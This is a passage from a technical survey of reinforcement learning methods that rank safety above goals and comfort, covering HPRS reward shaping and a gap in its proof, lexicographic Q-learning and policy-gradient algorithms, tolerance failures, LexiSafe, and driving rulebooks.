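where *l* is the lowest value that *f* can take. The score is 1 when the condition holds and falls to 0 at the largest possible violation. For the lap, it equals the fraction of the track that the car has completed. For a speed limit of 3.5 m/s on a car that can reach 5.5 m/s, driving at 4.5 m/s scores 0.5.

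The potential adds up the scores *r* of all the requirements φ, after multiplying each by the scores of every requirement in a higher class:

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi}\Big(\prod_{\varphi' \prec \varphi} r(\varphi',s)\Big)\, r(\varphi,s).$$

The symbol ≺ means "ranks above". Suppose a car has one safety rule, a target and two comfort rules. It is safe, halfway round the track, and scores 1 and 0.5 for comfort. Its potential is

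$$1 + (1)(0.5) + (1)(0.5)(1) + (1)(0.5)(0.5) = 2.25 .$$

If the car breaks the safety rule, every term contains a factor of 0, so the potential is 0.

This is a form of gated reward, in which goal progress counts only to the degree that safety is satisfied. Some rewards for language models also multiply scores in this way. A weighted sum with equal weights would give 3 to a car that has hit the wall but completed the lap comfortably, and 1 to a safe car that has made no progress and scores nothing for comfort. The HPRS formula gives them 0 and 1. Even with several safety rules, a safe state always has a higher potential than an unsafe one. If the agent breaks one of three rules, for example, the other two contribute 2 in total, but a safe state scores at least 3.

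The formula does not rank the target strictly above comfort. In the driving task, which has five comfort rules, a car that has completed 90% of the lap and scores 0 on all five has a potential of 1.9, while a car that is only halfway round but satisfies all five has a potential of 4. The formula multiplies comfort by progress, so comfort adds little at the start of the lap, but near the finish the five rules together contribute up to five times as much as the lap itself.

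### Where the optimality proof breaks down

Berducci and colleagues train the agent on the reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$$

and state that its best policy is also best under the base reward *R*. Their proof assumes an episodic task without discounting. It rewrites the equation for the action values and concludes that shaping shifts all the values in a state by the same amount. That step is valid only if the potential is zero where the episode ends, and neither the statement nor the proof includes this condition. In HPRS the final potential depends on how the episode ends, so the shaped return contains an extra Ψ(end) − Ψ(start).

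The extra term can change the best policy. Suppose the car in the worked example, with its potential of 2.25, comes to a difficult bend. If it drives on, it has a 40% chance of finishing the lap with both comfort rules satisfied and a 60% chance of crashing. It can also hold its current state until time runs out. The table shows the return from this point on, without discounting:

| Outcome | Base reward | HPRS as published | Zero potential at the end |
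|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 1 + 4 − 2.25 = 2.75 | 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 − 2.25 = −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Wait | 0 | 2.25 − 2.25 = 0 | −2.25 |
| Average when driving on | 0.4 | −0.25 | −1.85 |

Driving on is best under the base reward and also when the final potential is zero (−1.85 against −2.25 for waiting). With the published formula, waiting is best unless the chance of finishing is above 45%. The error in the proof therefore makes the car more cautious in this case.

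The safety scores affect the reward only because of this error. A safety violation ends the episode, so the scores can differ from 1 only in the final state. If the designer set the potential there to zero, as the theorem requires, the scores would never affect the reward. The agent's only incentive to avoid a crash would then come from the base reward, because a crash ends its chance of reaching the target.

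With the published formula, a car that crashes loses its whole potential, which acts as a penalty that grows during the lap. The loss is 1 at the start, 2.25 in the worked example and nearly 7 just before the finish for a car that satisfies all five comfort rules. As with any finite penalty, the chance of a higher score can outweigh it. Suppose the car can drive in a way that always finishes the lap and scores 0.5 on each comfort rule, which gives a total of 1 + 2 + 2.5 = 5.5 before subtracting the starting potential. A second way of driving satisfies all five rules at the finish, which raises the total to 8, but sometimes ends in a crash, which gives 0. The second option has the higher average total as long as the crash risk is below 31%, so the car would risk a crash for more comfort, which reverses the intended order.

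### Shaping without a discount in discounted training

The proof assumes no discounting, but the experiments used it. *HPRS* lists a discount factor of 0.99 for four of its eight tasks and states that the implementation followed the undiscounted formula. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, an earlier version of the work, used 0.99 for all five of their tasks. The difference in potential then splits into two parts:

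$$\Psi(s') - \Psi(s) = \big[\gamma\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Psi(s').$$

The part in brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The rest adds a reward of 1% of the potential at every step, or 0.0225 in the worked example. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares shaping methods for a walking humanoid robot, uses the term "direct shaping" for rewarding the score itself rather than improvements in it. At a discount factor of 0.99, HPRS therefore includes a small amount of direct shaping.

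This continually rewards the agent for staying in safe, advanced and comfortable states, and a crash ends that reward. But it also weakens the penalty for a later crash. If the potential rises by 1 now and falls by 1 a hundred steps later, the loss counts for only 0.37, so the agent has a net gain of 0.63. If the shaping term and the agent used the same discount, the two changes would cancel.

To make the theorem hold, a designer could use γΨ(*s*′) − Ψ(*s*) as the shaping term, set the final potential to zero and include a penalty for violations in the base reward. The size of that penalty would determine how much safety counts, and the potential would only affect the speed of learning.

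### Results on eight simulated tasks

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks. In one, a cart balancing a pole must pass under an obstacle that hangs above the track. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to tilt it, giving up comfort to reach the target safely. The other tasks were landing a spacecraft beside an obstacle, walking on two legs over flat or difficult ground, driving alone or behind another car, and walking a four-legged robot (Ant) or a humanoid to a target.

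The comparison methods included the reward that experts had designed for each environment and two weighted sums of the requirements. One sum gave every requirement the same weight. The other used 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. Berducci and colleagues tested the trained agents in 500 episodes per task and method. The first column of results gives the share of episodes in which HPRS agents broke no safety rule. The others give the share in which agents stayed safe and also reached the target:

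| Task | HPRS, safe | HPRS | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 92% | 87% | 78% | 90% | 78% |
| Lunar lander | 91% | 91% | 72% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 96% | 96% | 99% | 40% | 43% |
| Walker, difficult ground | 85% | 85% | 29% | 3% | 3% |
| Driving alone | 97% | 73% | 74% | 69% | 75% |
| Following a car | 100% | 99% | 97% | 73% | 81% |
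| Ant | 90% | 90% | 96% | 73% | 7% |
| Humanoid | 99% | 74% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

HPRS was the most consistent method. In the two most contrasting comparisons, both already in the 2021 preprint, weighted sums did about as well as HPRS on the solo driving task, but on difficult ground, walkers trained with them were safe and on target in only 3% of episodes, compared with 85% for HPRS. Results with fixed weights also depended heavily on the weights chosen. Halving the weight from each class to the next reduced Ant's success from 73% to 7%. Berducci and colleagues argue that a sum treats the requirements as independent, while the products capture how they depend on each other. However, they tried only two sets of weights, so a carefully tuned sum might have done better.

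In the reported results, HPRS came within 5% of the best method on every task, on a measure that multiplies success by the satisfaction of comfort rules. But on success alone, HPRS was 25 percentage points behind the expert reward on the humanoid.

HPRS did not generally produce the safest agents either. It had the highest safety rate on only two of the eight tasks, and on the humanoid it shared first place. On difficult ground, a method that scores a whole episode by its worst-satisfied requirement produced the safest agents, at 98%, but they never reached the target, so HPRS was far more useful there. On the lander, though, agents trained with the expert reward were safe in 98% of episodes, compared with 91% for HPRS. Two of the other methods were also slightly safer than HPRS on that task.

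### Scoring an episode by class

Each reward has its own scale, so Berducci and colleagues compared training progress with a separate score that the agents did not train on. For an episode τ, it is

$$F(\tau) = \sigma_S + \tfrac12\,\sigma_T + \tfrac14\,\bar\sigma_C .$$

Here σ<sub>*S*</sub> is 1 if the agent satisfied all safety requirements and 0 otherwise, and σ<sub>*T*</sub> is defined the same way for the target. The last term is the average share of steps on which the comfort conditions held. An unsafe episode scores at most 0.75, a safe one at least 1, and one that is both safe and on target at least 1.5. Within a single episode, comfort therefore cannot make up for missing the target, and the target and comfort together cannot make up for a safety violation.

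The learning curves show scores averaged over many episodes, and these averages do not preserve the order of safety, target and comfort. An agent that is always safe but never reaches the target averages at most 1.25, while one that crashes in 20% of its episodes and does everything right in the rest averages at least 1.4. The separate safety rates are therefore more informative than the average score when safety has absolute priority.

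### What the comfort rules changed

To find out whether the lowest class had any effect, Berducci and colleagues also trained agents without comfort requirements. The table shows how often agents satisfied some of the comfort conditions:

| Condition | With comfort rules | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: body upright | 80% | 33% |
| Driving alone: below maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Driving alone: above minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
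| Driving alone: smooth controls | 70% | 32% |
| Following a car: not too close | 55% | 85% |
| Following a car: not too far behind | 90% | 61% |
| Ant: low effort | 59% | 2% |

Adding the comfort rules improved most conditions, some by a lot, but made two worse. The solo car slowed down so much that it was below its minimum speed about half the time, although it could have satisfied both speed rules by driving at 2 to 3.5 m/s. The following car stayed within its maximum distance more often, but also came too close more often. The ordering does not settle conflicts between comfort rules in the same class.

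This experiment compared only how well the agents satisfied the comfort conditions, so it does not show whether the comfort rules made them less safe or less successful. Berducci and colleagues did not run a similar test for the safety scores. Training agents with the potential set to zero at the end of each episode would have shown how much their safety depended on losing potential in a crash.

### Tests on race cars

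Berducci and colleagues also transferred the driving policies to real one-tenth-scale race cars. They built tracks in their laboratory, mapped them and trained the policies on simulated copies. During training, they varied sensor noise and the response of the motors and steering so the policies would work despite differences between the simulator and the real car. Each car measured distances with a laser scanner, and its policy set a speed and steering angle ten times per second.

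The solo-driving policy trained on tracks of 21.25 and 51.65 m, then drove a real car around the shorter one and completed a full lap. The car-following policy was trained and tested on a 13.5 m track, where the car followed another vehicle at a comfortable distance. The tests show that the policies can work on real hardware without further training. Berducci and colleagues do not give collision rates for the real cars, so the tests provide little evidence about how often the policies would fail.

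They also note that they tested at most seven requirements per task, and that the potential needs scores that change smoothly with the state. The safety scores do not change smoothly, so, like a penalty for contact, they give the car no warning before it crashes.

### Moving safety out of the potential

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a version of HPRS that turns each safety rule into a constraint with its own cost limit. A violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the expected cost is the probability of failure, discounted by when it happens. The potential contains only the target and comfort scores, and the shaping reward is γΨ(*s*′) − Ψ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor used in training.

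This fits the theorem better. If the potential is zero at the end of each episode, shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount from a given start and leaves the costs unchanged. So the same policies meet the limits, and the best of them remains the best. Berducci and Grosu send every finished episode to a final state. That would be a natural place to set the potential to zero, but they do not specify its value there.

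They also check each new policy before the agent uses it:

1. The agent collects episodes with its current policy and uses some of them to train a candidate.
2. It estimates the candidate's costs from the remaining episodes, giving more weight to those that the candidate would have been more likely to produce.
3. It calculates an upper confidence bound for each cost and accepts the candidate only if every bound is at or below its threshold. The threshold can be an acceptable cost or the estimated cost of the current policy.

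With the second kind of threshold, the method guarantees only that a new policy is probably no less safe than the current one, which may be unsafe. The guarantee applies to one update at a time. If each update has a 5% chance of making the policy less safe, the chance that at least one of 20 independent updates does so is 64%. The estimates also become unreliable over long episodes. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the current one to take each of 200 recorded actions, that episode counts 7.3 times as much as it otherwise would.

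Berducci and Grosu evaluated the shaping and the policy check separately. They tested the check on a simple cart-pole task with episodes of 200 steps, allowing a 5% chance of error per update. With a well-chosen learning rate, training steadily increased the return and reduced the cost with or without the check, but it was faster without it. With a learning rate ten times as high, the cost swung widely without the check, while training with the check continued to improve with only small fluctuations. The checked method kept the current policy when it had too little data to confirm that a candidate was safe enough.

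## Learning with ranked objectives instead of one sum

A designer who adds a safety penalty to the goal reward has to decide how large the penalty should be relative to that reward. Lexicographic learning avoids this decision because it never adds the two together. The agent learns separate safety and goal values for each action. It discards actions whose safety value is too low, then picks the remaining action with the highest goal value.

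In the two-route example, 10% of trips through the corridor lead to a collision. If each collision has a safety reward of −1, the corridor's safety value is −0.10 and the detour's is 0. The task values, which leave out collisions, are 6 for the corridor and 2 for the detour. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robot can choose only actions whose safety value is within 0.05 of the best one. The corridor's safety value is 0.10 below the detour's, so the robot takes the detour, and would even if the corridor's task value were 6,000. With a tolerance of 0.15, both routes are allowed, and the robot takes the corridor because its task value is higher.

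The designer still has to choose a tolerance, but it is measured in collisions per trip. If the designer doubles the penalty for each step, the tolerance can stay the same, whereas a collision penalty would have to double too.

The idea entered reinforcement learning in 1998 with *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that its algorithm uses a threshold, a fixed level above which an objective counts as satisfied. A tolerance is instead measured from the best available option, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose the detour has a collision risk of 8%. With a threshold of −0.05, neither route is safe enough, so the robot takes the safer one, the detour. With a tolerance of 0.05, the corridor remains eligible because it is only 0.02 worse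 than the detour, and the robot chooses it for its higher task value.

### One value estimate per objective

Skalse and colleagues generalised the 1998 algorithm and proved that their version converges. The agent keeps an estimate *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) for each objective *i*, which predicts the return on that objective after action *a* in state *s*. It usually chooses an action as follows:

1. It finds the highest safety estimate and keeps every action within the tolerance τ of it.
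2. It does the same for each lower objective in turn, looking only at the actions that are left.
3. It picks at random among the actions that survive every round.

Occasionally it tries a random action instead, in order to explore. After each step, it updates every estimate:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big].$$

Here α is the learning rate, *s*′ is the next state, and Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*′) contains the actions that remain after applying all objectives ranked above *i*. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions.

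The restriction matters when the robot plans ahead. Suppose it can serve a nearby customer for a return of 4 or spend one step driving to the junction where the corridor and the detour begin. The unrestricted maximum gives the junction a value of 6, so driving there appears to return 5. The robot drives there, has to take the detour for safety, and ends up with 1. The restricted maximum gives the junction a value of 2, so the robot serves the nearby customer.

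### Conditions for convergence

The proof by Skalse and colleagues guarantees that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
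- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions in the same state, for every objective.

The last condition has to refer to the smallest non-zero gap, because two equally safe actions have a gap of zero. In the two-route example, the safety gap is 0.10, so a tolerance of 0.05 meets the condition and 0.15 does not.

The tolerance has to be above zero because learned estimates are never exact. If two safe routes have estimated safety values of −0.0003 and −0.0001, an agent with no tolerance always takes the second, however much longer it is. The tolerance also has an upper limit, but the designer usually can't know it in advance because it depends on values the agent has yet to learn.

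The tolerance can start larger and shrink to zero, but it has to shrink more slowly than the errors in the estimates, or the agent will wrongly discard actions that are equally safe. Another option is to set the tolerance as a share of the best value, which helps when the scale of the reward is unknown. In the two-route example, however, the best safety value is 0, so the tolerance would also be 0.

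A tolerance that is too large can also do more harm than its size suggests, because the agent applies it again at every decision. Suppose a delivery route has ten junctions, and at each one the robot chooses between a safe detour and a faster corridor with a 1% collision risk. The corridor adds only 0.01 expected collisions, so a tolerance of 0.05 always permits it. The robot takes all ten corridors and has 0.10 expected collisions, twice the tolerance. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ) once learning has converged. With a tolerance τ of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is five discounted collisions.

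The same bound applies to the second objective, but the third has no bound, because an action that passes only because of the tolerance may be arbitrarily bad on it. A designer who ranks collisions, traffic rules and speed, in that order, therefore has no guarantee about speed unless the tolerance meets the last condition.

### Ranking with policy gradients

The value-based method compares actions one by one, which is impractical when an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. Skalse and colleagues therefore also give a version for policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly. Let *K<sub>i</sub>*(θ) be the policy's performance on objective *i*, and let *k<sub>j</sub>* be the level it has already reached on a higher objective *j*. The agent then solves

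$$\text{maximise } K_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_j(\theta) \ge k_j - \tau \quad \text{for every } j < i .$$

Learning with ranked objectives is a constrained problem, which the algorithm solves with Lagrange multipliers. The safety limit comes from the best safety level the agent has found, not from the designer. The agent learns all objectives at the same time, but it learns safety fastest and each lower-ranked objective more slowly, so that each one adapts to nearly settled results for the objectives ranked above it.

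A tolerance of 0.05 permits different behaviour in the two versions. The value-based robot never takes the corridor, but a policy-gradient robot could take it on half of all trips if the tolerance stays fixed, because the tolerance applies to the policy's average. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the tolerance to zero during training.

This version has the same convergence guarantees as the algorithm it builds on. With A2C, a basic policy gradient method, it converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves safety but a very different policy might. With PPO, it converges to a global optimum under stronger assumptions, including that the neural networks are very wide.

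### Tests on a cart, a grid and a crossing

Skalse and colleagues compared their ranked learners with RCPO and two other constrained methods on three simulated tasks. The ranked learners were LDQN, the value-based method with a neural network, and the two policy gradient versions, LA2C and LPPO. All three minimised cost first.

In the first task, a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe region. All three ranked learners became quite safe. LDQN earned about as much reward as learners that ignored safety, while LA2C and LPPO were even safer but earned less.

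The second task was a large grid with a goal and unsafe squares, where each step had a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction. LDQN was the safest but earned no reward. Ranking safety first may require this, since random moves make any path near an unsafe square risky. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and earned the most reward.

In the third task, a car had to get through an intersection with dense traffic. It received a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every method collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but the learners improved at reaching their destination. LA2C and RCPO earned about as much reward as learners that ignored collisions.

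Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, which is reasonable if the second objective is harmless, but here the agent drove through traffic without having learned to avoid other cars. Ranking objectives protects the first one only if the agent can tell which actions serve it better. When all actions look equally dangerous, the agent chooses whichever best serves the goal.

The comparison also favours the ranked learners on safety, because it allowed the constrained methods some cost. RCPO's cost limit was 10 on the cart task, 5 on the grid and 1 at the intersection.

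### What remains without continuity

In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of a single number if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. A strict ranking of objectives violates only continuity. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the preferences amount to maximising a list of expected values in order of priority. The agent compares two options by going down their lists and chooses the one with the higher value at the first difference.

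In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava and colleagues extended this result to tasks with many steps. They added a requirement called memorylessness, under which past events do not change how the agent ranks possible futures. Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. The Safety First axiom, under which any chance of disaster outweighs any gain, fixes it at two:

$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\; u'(o)) & \text{if outcome } o \text{ is safe},\\ (-1,\; 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is the disaster}. \end{cases}$$

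Here *u*′ is an ordinary score for safe outcomes. Suppose a collision in the corridor counts as a disaster and ends the trip. The corridor then has an expected utility of 0.9 × (0, 6) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.1, 5.4), and the detour has (0, 2). The detour ranks higher because its first number is larger, and the second numbers don't affect the result.

For a step *e* followed by a continuation *h*, the two numbers are

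$$u_1 = u_1(h), \qquad u_2 = \big(1+u_1(h)\big)\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(h),$$

where *r*(*e*) is the step's reward and γ(*e*) its discount. This applies to steps that neither cause a disaster nor end the run. The factor 1 + *u*<sub>1</sub>(*h*) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so the reward for each step counts only to that degree. This resembles a gated reward, but a high second number can never make up for a lower first one.

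The result keeps most of the reward hypothesis. The agent still maximises an expected total of step-by-step rewards, but each reward is a list instead of a single number. Anyone who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence but believes that no single number can express a goal must accept a ranking of objectives. They cannot use a limit on average cost instead, because it violates independence.

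Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, do express a ranking with tolerances as one reward, by letting it be minus infinity. Let *c<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if action *a* is within the tolerance for objective *i* and 0 otherwise. With *n* objectives, the combined value is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a).$$

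Since ln 1 = 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, permitted actions keep their value on the last objective, and no forbidden action can have the highest value. With a tolerance of 0.05, the detour has a value of 2 and the corridor has a value of minus infinity. This does not contradict Hausner's theorem, which concerns finite numbers. The designer also can't write the reward in advance, because which actions are forbidden depends on safety values that the agent must first learn.

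### Why tolerances break the theory

Under an exact ranking, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal if it picks the best-ranked action in each state. A tolerance undermines this result because it makes preferences run in a circle. Suppose there are three routes:

| Route | Collision risk | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2 |
| B | 4% | 4 |
| C | 8% | 6 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, B beats A because they tie on safety and B has the higher task value. C beats B for the same reason, but A beats C because its risk is 0.08 lower. The algorithm reaches a decision despite this cycle because it compares every route with the safest one, A. It discards C and takes B. If building work then closes A, B becomes the safest remaining route and the robot switches to C, reversing its earlier choice between B and C.

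Tercan and Prabhu show that the problem extends to sequences of decisions. Q-learning uses the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best action afterwards. With tolerances or thresholds, the agent may later choose an action that is not the best for the first objective, so its value estimates describe a policy that it does not follow.

Their example is a small maze in which reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding penalty tiles ranks second. The straight path from the start to the goal takes two moves and crosses a penalty tile, while the detour around it takes four. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the goal value is 10 × 0.9 = 9 for moving straight ahead and 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 for beginning the detour, so the tolerance must be at least 1.71 to allow the detour. Next to the goal, entering it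 is worth 10 and wasting a move first is worth 9, so the tolerance must be below 1 to rule out wasted moves.

No tolerance satisfies both requirements. With a tolerance of 1.71, the agent can keep wasting moves beside the goal, because each delay falls within the tolerance and the second objective gives it no reason to finish. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a single tolerance can work in this maze only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, far lower than designers normally use. A fixed threshold also fails, because the agent ignores the penalty tiles if only the final move into the goal meets the threshold, and need not reach the goal if every move does.

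A related failure can occur when safety ranks first, as it usually does in the tasks discussed here. Tercan and Prabhu cite a 2011 study by Vamplew and colleagues, in which thresholded learning failed when the first objective collected rewards along the way. Collision costs also accumulate along the way. The value estimates include only future costs, so a robot that has used up its risk allowance gets a new one at the next junction, as on the route with ten corridors. Adding the remaining allowance to the agent's state, as Sauté does, would let the robot keep track of it.

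This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Skalse and colleagues' method when its tolerance is tiny, because the method then approximates an exact ranking. That doesn't help a designer who wants a generous tolerance or a threshold for "safe enough".

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Policy gradient methods don't need the Bellman equation to define the best policy, so Tercan and Prabhu used them. Their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) calculates a gradient for each objective, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. It then takes a step to improve the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold, after removing any part of the step that would harm the objectives above it.

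For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, with a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a goal gradient of (−1, 1). Following the goal gradient would reduce safety. Removing the part that conflicts with safety leaves (0, 1), which improves the goal and, for a very small step, leaves safety unchanged. Real steps are larger and can still reduce safety, so LPA can require a direction that also improves safety slightly.

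Tercan and Prabhu tested LPA on two mazes where they expected the value-based methods to fail. LPA can solve such tasks, but not reliably. When the first objective was to avoid penalty tiles and the second was speed, seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid the tiles, only four of ten did.

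Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, look for the permitted step closest to the one that the goal alone would suggest. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of objective *i*, they solve

$$\min_d \lVert d - g_N \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top} d \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,N .$$

The step *d* must not reduce any of the first *N* objectives, as estimated from their gradients. Before each update, the algorithm picks *N* at random, so it sometimes trains the safety rules alone and sometimes includes the goal. If no useful step exists, it drops the lowest-ranked objective and tries again. On the task with one goal, a specialised solver found each step in 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver. This advantage disappeared with 100 goals.

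The main test used a simulated agent that had to stay on a square map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order. The table shows average returns over ten training runs, where 100 is the maximum for staying on the map and 0 means that the agent never entered the obstacle:

| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
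| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL, no random choice of *N* | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

LPPG-RL was the only method that avoided the obstacle, and its goal return was about 40% lower than LPA's. Qiu and colleagues explain that the other methods focused on the goal early in training and got stuck on a route through the obstacle. With two goals, choosing *N* at random raised agents' score on the higher-ranked goal from 199 to 587 and lowered their score on the other from 604 to 459.

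However, the highest-ranked objective was staying on the map. LPPG-RL averaged 98 on this objective and the others averaged 100, so an exact ranking puts it last. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover exploration noise and count the objective as satisfied, which amounts to applying a tolerance after seeing the results.

In a test with a simulated humanoid, staying upright ranked first, moving forward second and saving effort third. Compared with PPO on the usual weighted sum, LPPG-RL moved forward faster (108 against 62) and used less effort (16 against 27), but scored slightly lower on the top priority, staying upright (543 against 571). This last difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the random choice of *N*, which devotes only part of the training to staying upright.

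### Safety first with recorded data

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that learn only from recorded data and so cannot cause accidents during training. Each training round first adjusts the policy to reduce cost, then to increase reward. A multiplier in the second phase discourages changes that would undo the cost reduction from the first. Both phases keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, because estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable.

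LexiSafe does not insist on the lowest possible cost. It treats every policy below a set cost limit as safe enough and looks for the highest reward among them, so its final objective is closer to a constraint than to a strict ranking. The results reflect this. Yang and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks and scaled the costs so that the limit was 1. The table gives averages for LexiSafe and the two existing methods that also stayed below the limit on every task:

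| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward | Cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe had the highest average reward, but it used much more of the cost allowance. FISOR had a lower cost than LexiSafe on all 12 tasks, so a strict ranking by cost would put it ahead on each one.

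Yang and colleagues also trained a version of LexiSafe with two ranked costs on a driving task. When crashes ranked above speeding, training reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then raised the reward while both costs stayed within their limits. When the ranking was reversed, speeding fell before crashes. They also trained agents on a weighted sum, with speeding weighted at 1 and crashes at 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. None of these agents was as safe as LexiSafe, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce crashes.

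This result is evidence against relying on a very large weight when learning from recorded data, but it does not isolate the effect of the ranking. LexiSafe also had separate value estimates and a limit for each cost, which the weighted sum lacked. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same limits and adjust the weights during training.

Yang and colleagues prove that the policy trained to minimise cost exceeds the cost limit by at most an error term that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The proof assumes that the recordings cover every situation the policy might encounter. A separate theorem bounds the lost reward of the policy trained to maximise reward. Neither result bounds the cost of the final policy, which depends on how well the multiplier preserves the safety learned in the first phase.

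## How the order among subtasks and rules is chosen

A lexicographic learner follows the ranking it is given. That ranking is simple to choose when there is only safety and a goal, but a self-driving car has rules about collisions, lane markings, clearance, speed and comfort, and it can't always satisfy all of them. Designers can set the order themselves, take it from traffic law, infer it from human behaviour or have a language model write rewards from instructions.

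### Classes fixed by the designer

HPRS sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort according to the operator the designer uses for each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives for Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2026) ranks five objectives for a car at intersections without traffic signals: safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), reducing risk, keeping to the lane, making progress, and comfort. Risk comes directly below safety because, if progress ranked above risk, the car would accept any near miss that saved time, as long as it didn't expect a collision.

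A designer can also use a ranking only to guide the choice of weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) ranks driving objectives in levels, scales each reward to between 0 and 1, and adds them up with weights that reflect the levels. If the car crashes, only the crash counts in that step's reward. In all other steps, several lower objectives can together outweigh a higher one unless the weights are far enough apart.

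*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does not rank its traffic rules. Its reward averages the scores of the rules that apply in the current scene and adds a small bonus for the share of those rules satisfied. Each rule's score therefore makes up half of the average when two rules apply and a tenth when ten do.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format for writing rules, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For example, a speed rule can measure how long the car exceeds the limit, so a car that has to exceed it does so as briefly as possible.

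A rulebook ranks some pairs of rules and can leave others unranked. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the car has four options:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
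| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose the rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between but unranked against each other. Then *b*, *c* and *d* all beat *a*, and *c* beats *d* because it is shorter. But *b* and *c* can't be compared, because *b* does better on lane keeping and *c* does better on clearance. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes *b* the best option, and reversing them makes *c* the best. Censi and colleagues ran both versions through the planner for a test car. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the other vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

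Leaving some pairs of rules unranked lets several people complete a rulebook in stages. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse an existing strict preference between trajectories: ranking a previously unranked pair, merging rules of equal rank into a suitable combined measure, and adding a new rule below all the others. A local authority could therefore refine a national rulebook in these ways without reversing its strict preferences, but adding a rule higher up might reverse them.

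### Turning the order into one score

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn a complete ranking into a single number. With *N* rules, a trajectory could satisfy any of 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations. The best satisfies every rule, the next best all but the lowest, and so on. Let ρ<sub>*i*</sub> measure how comfortably a trajectory satisfies rule *i*, with negative values for violations, and let step(ρ<sub>*i*</sub>) be 1 if the rule holds and 0 if not. The score is

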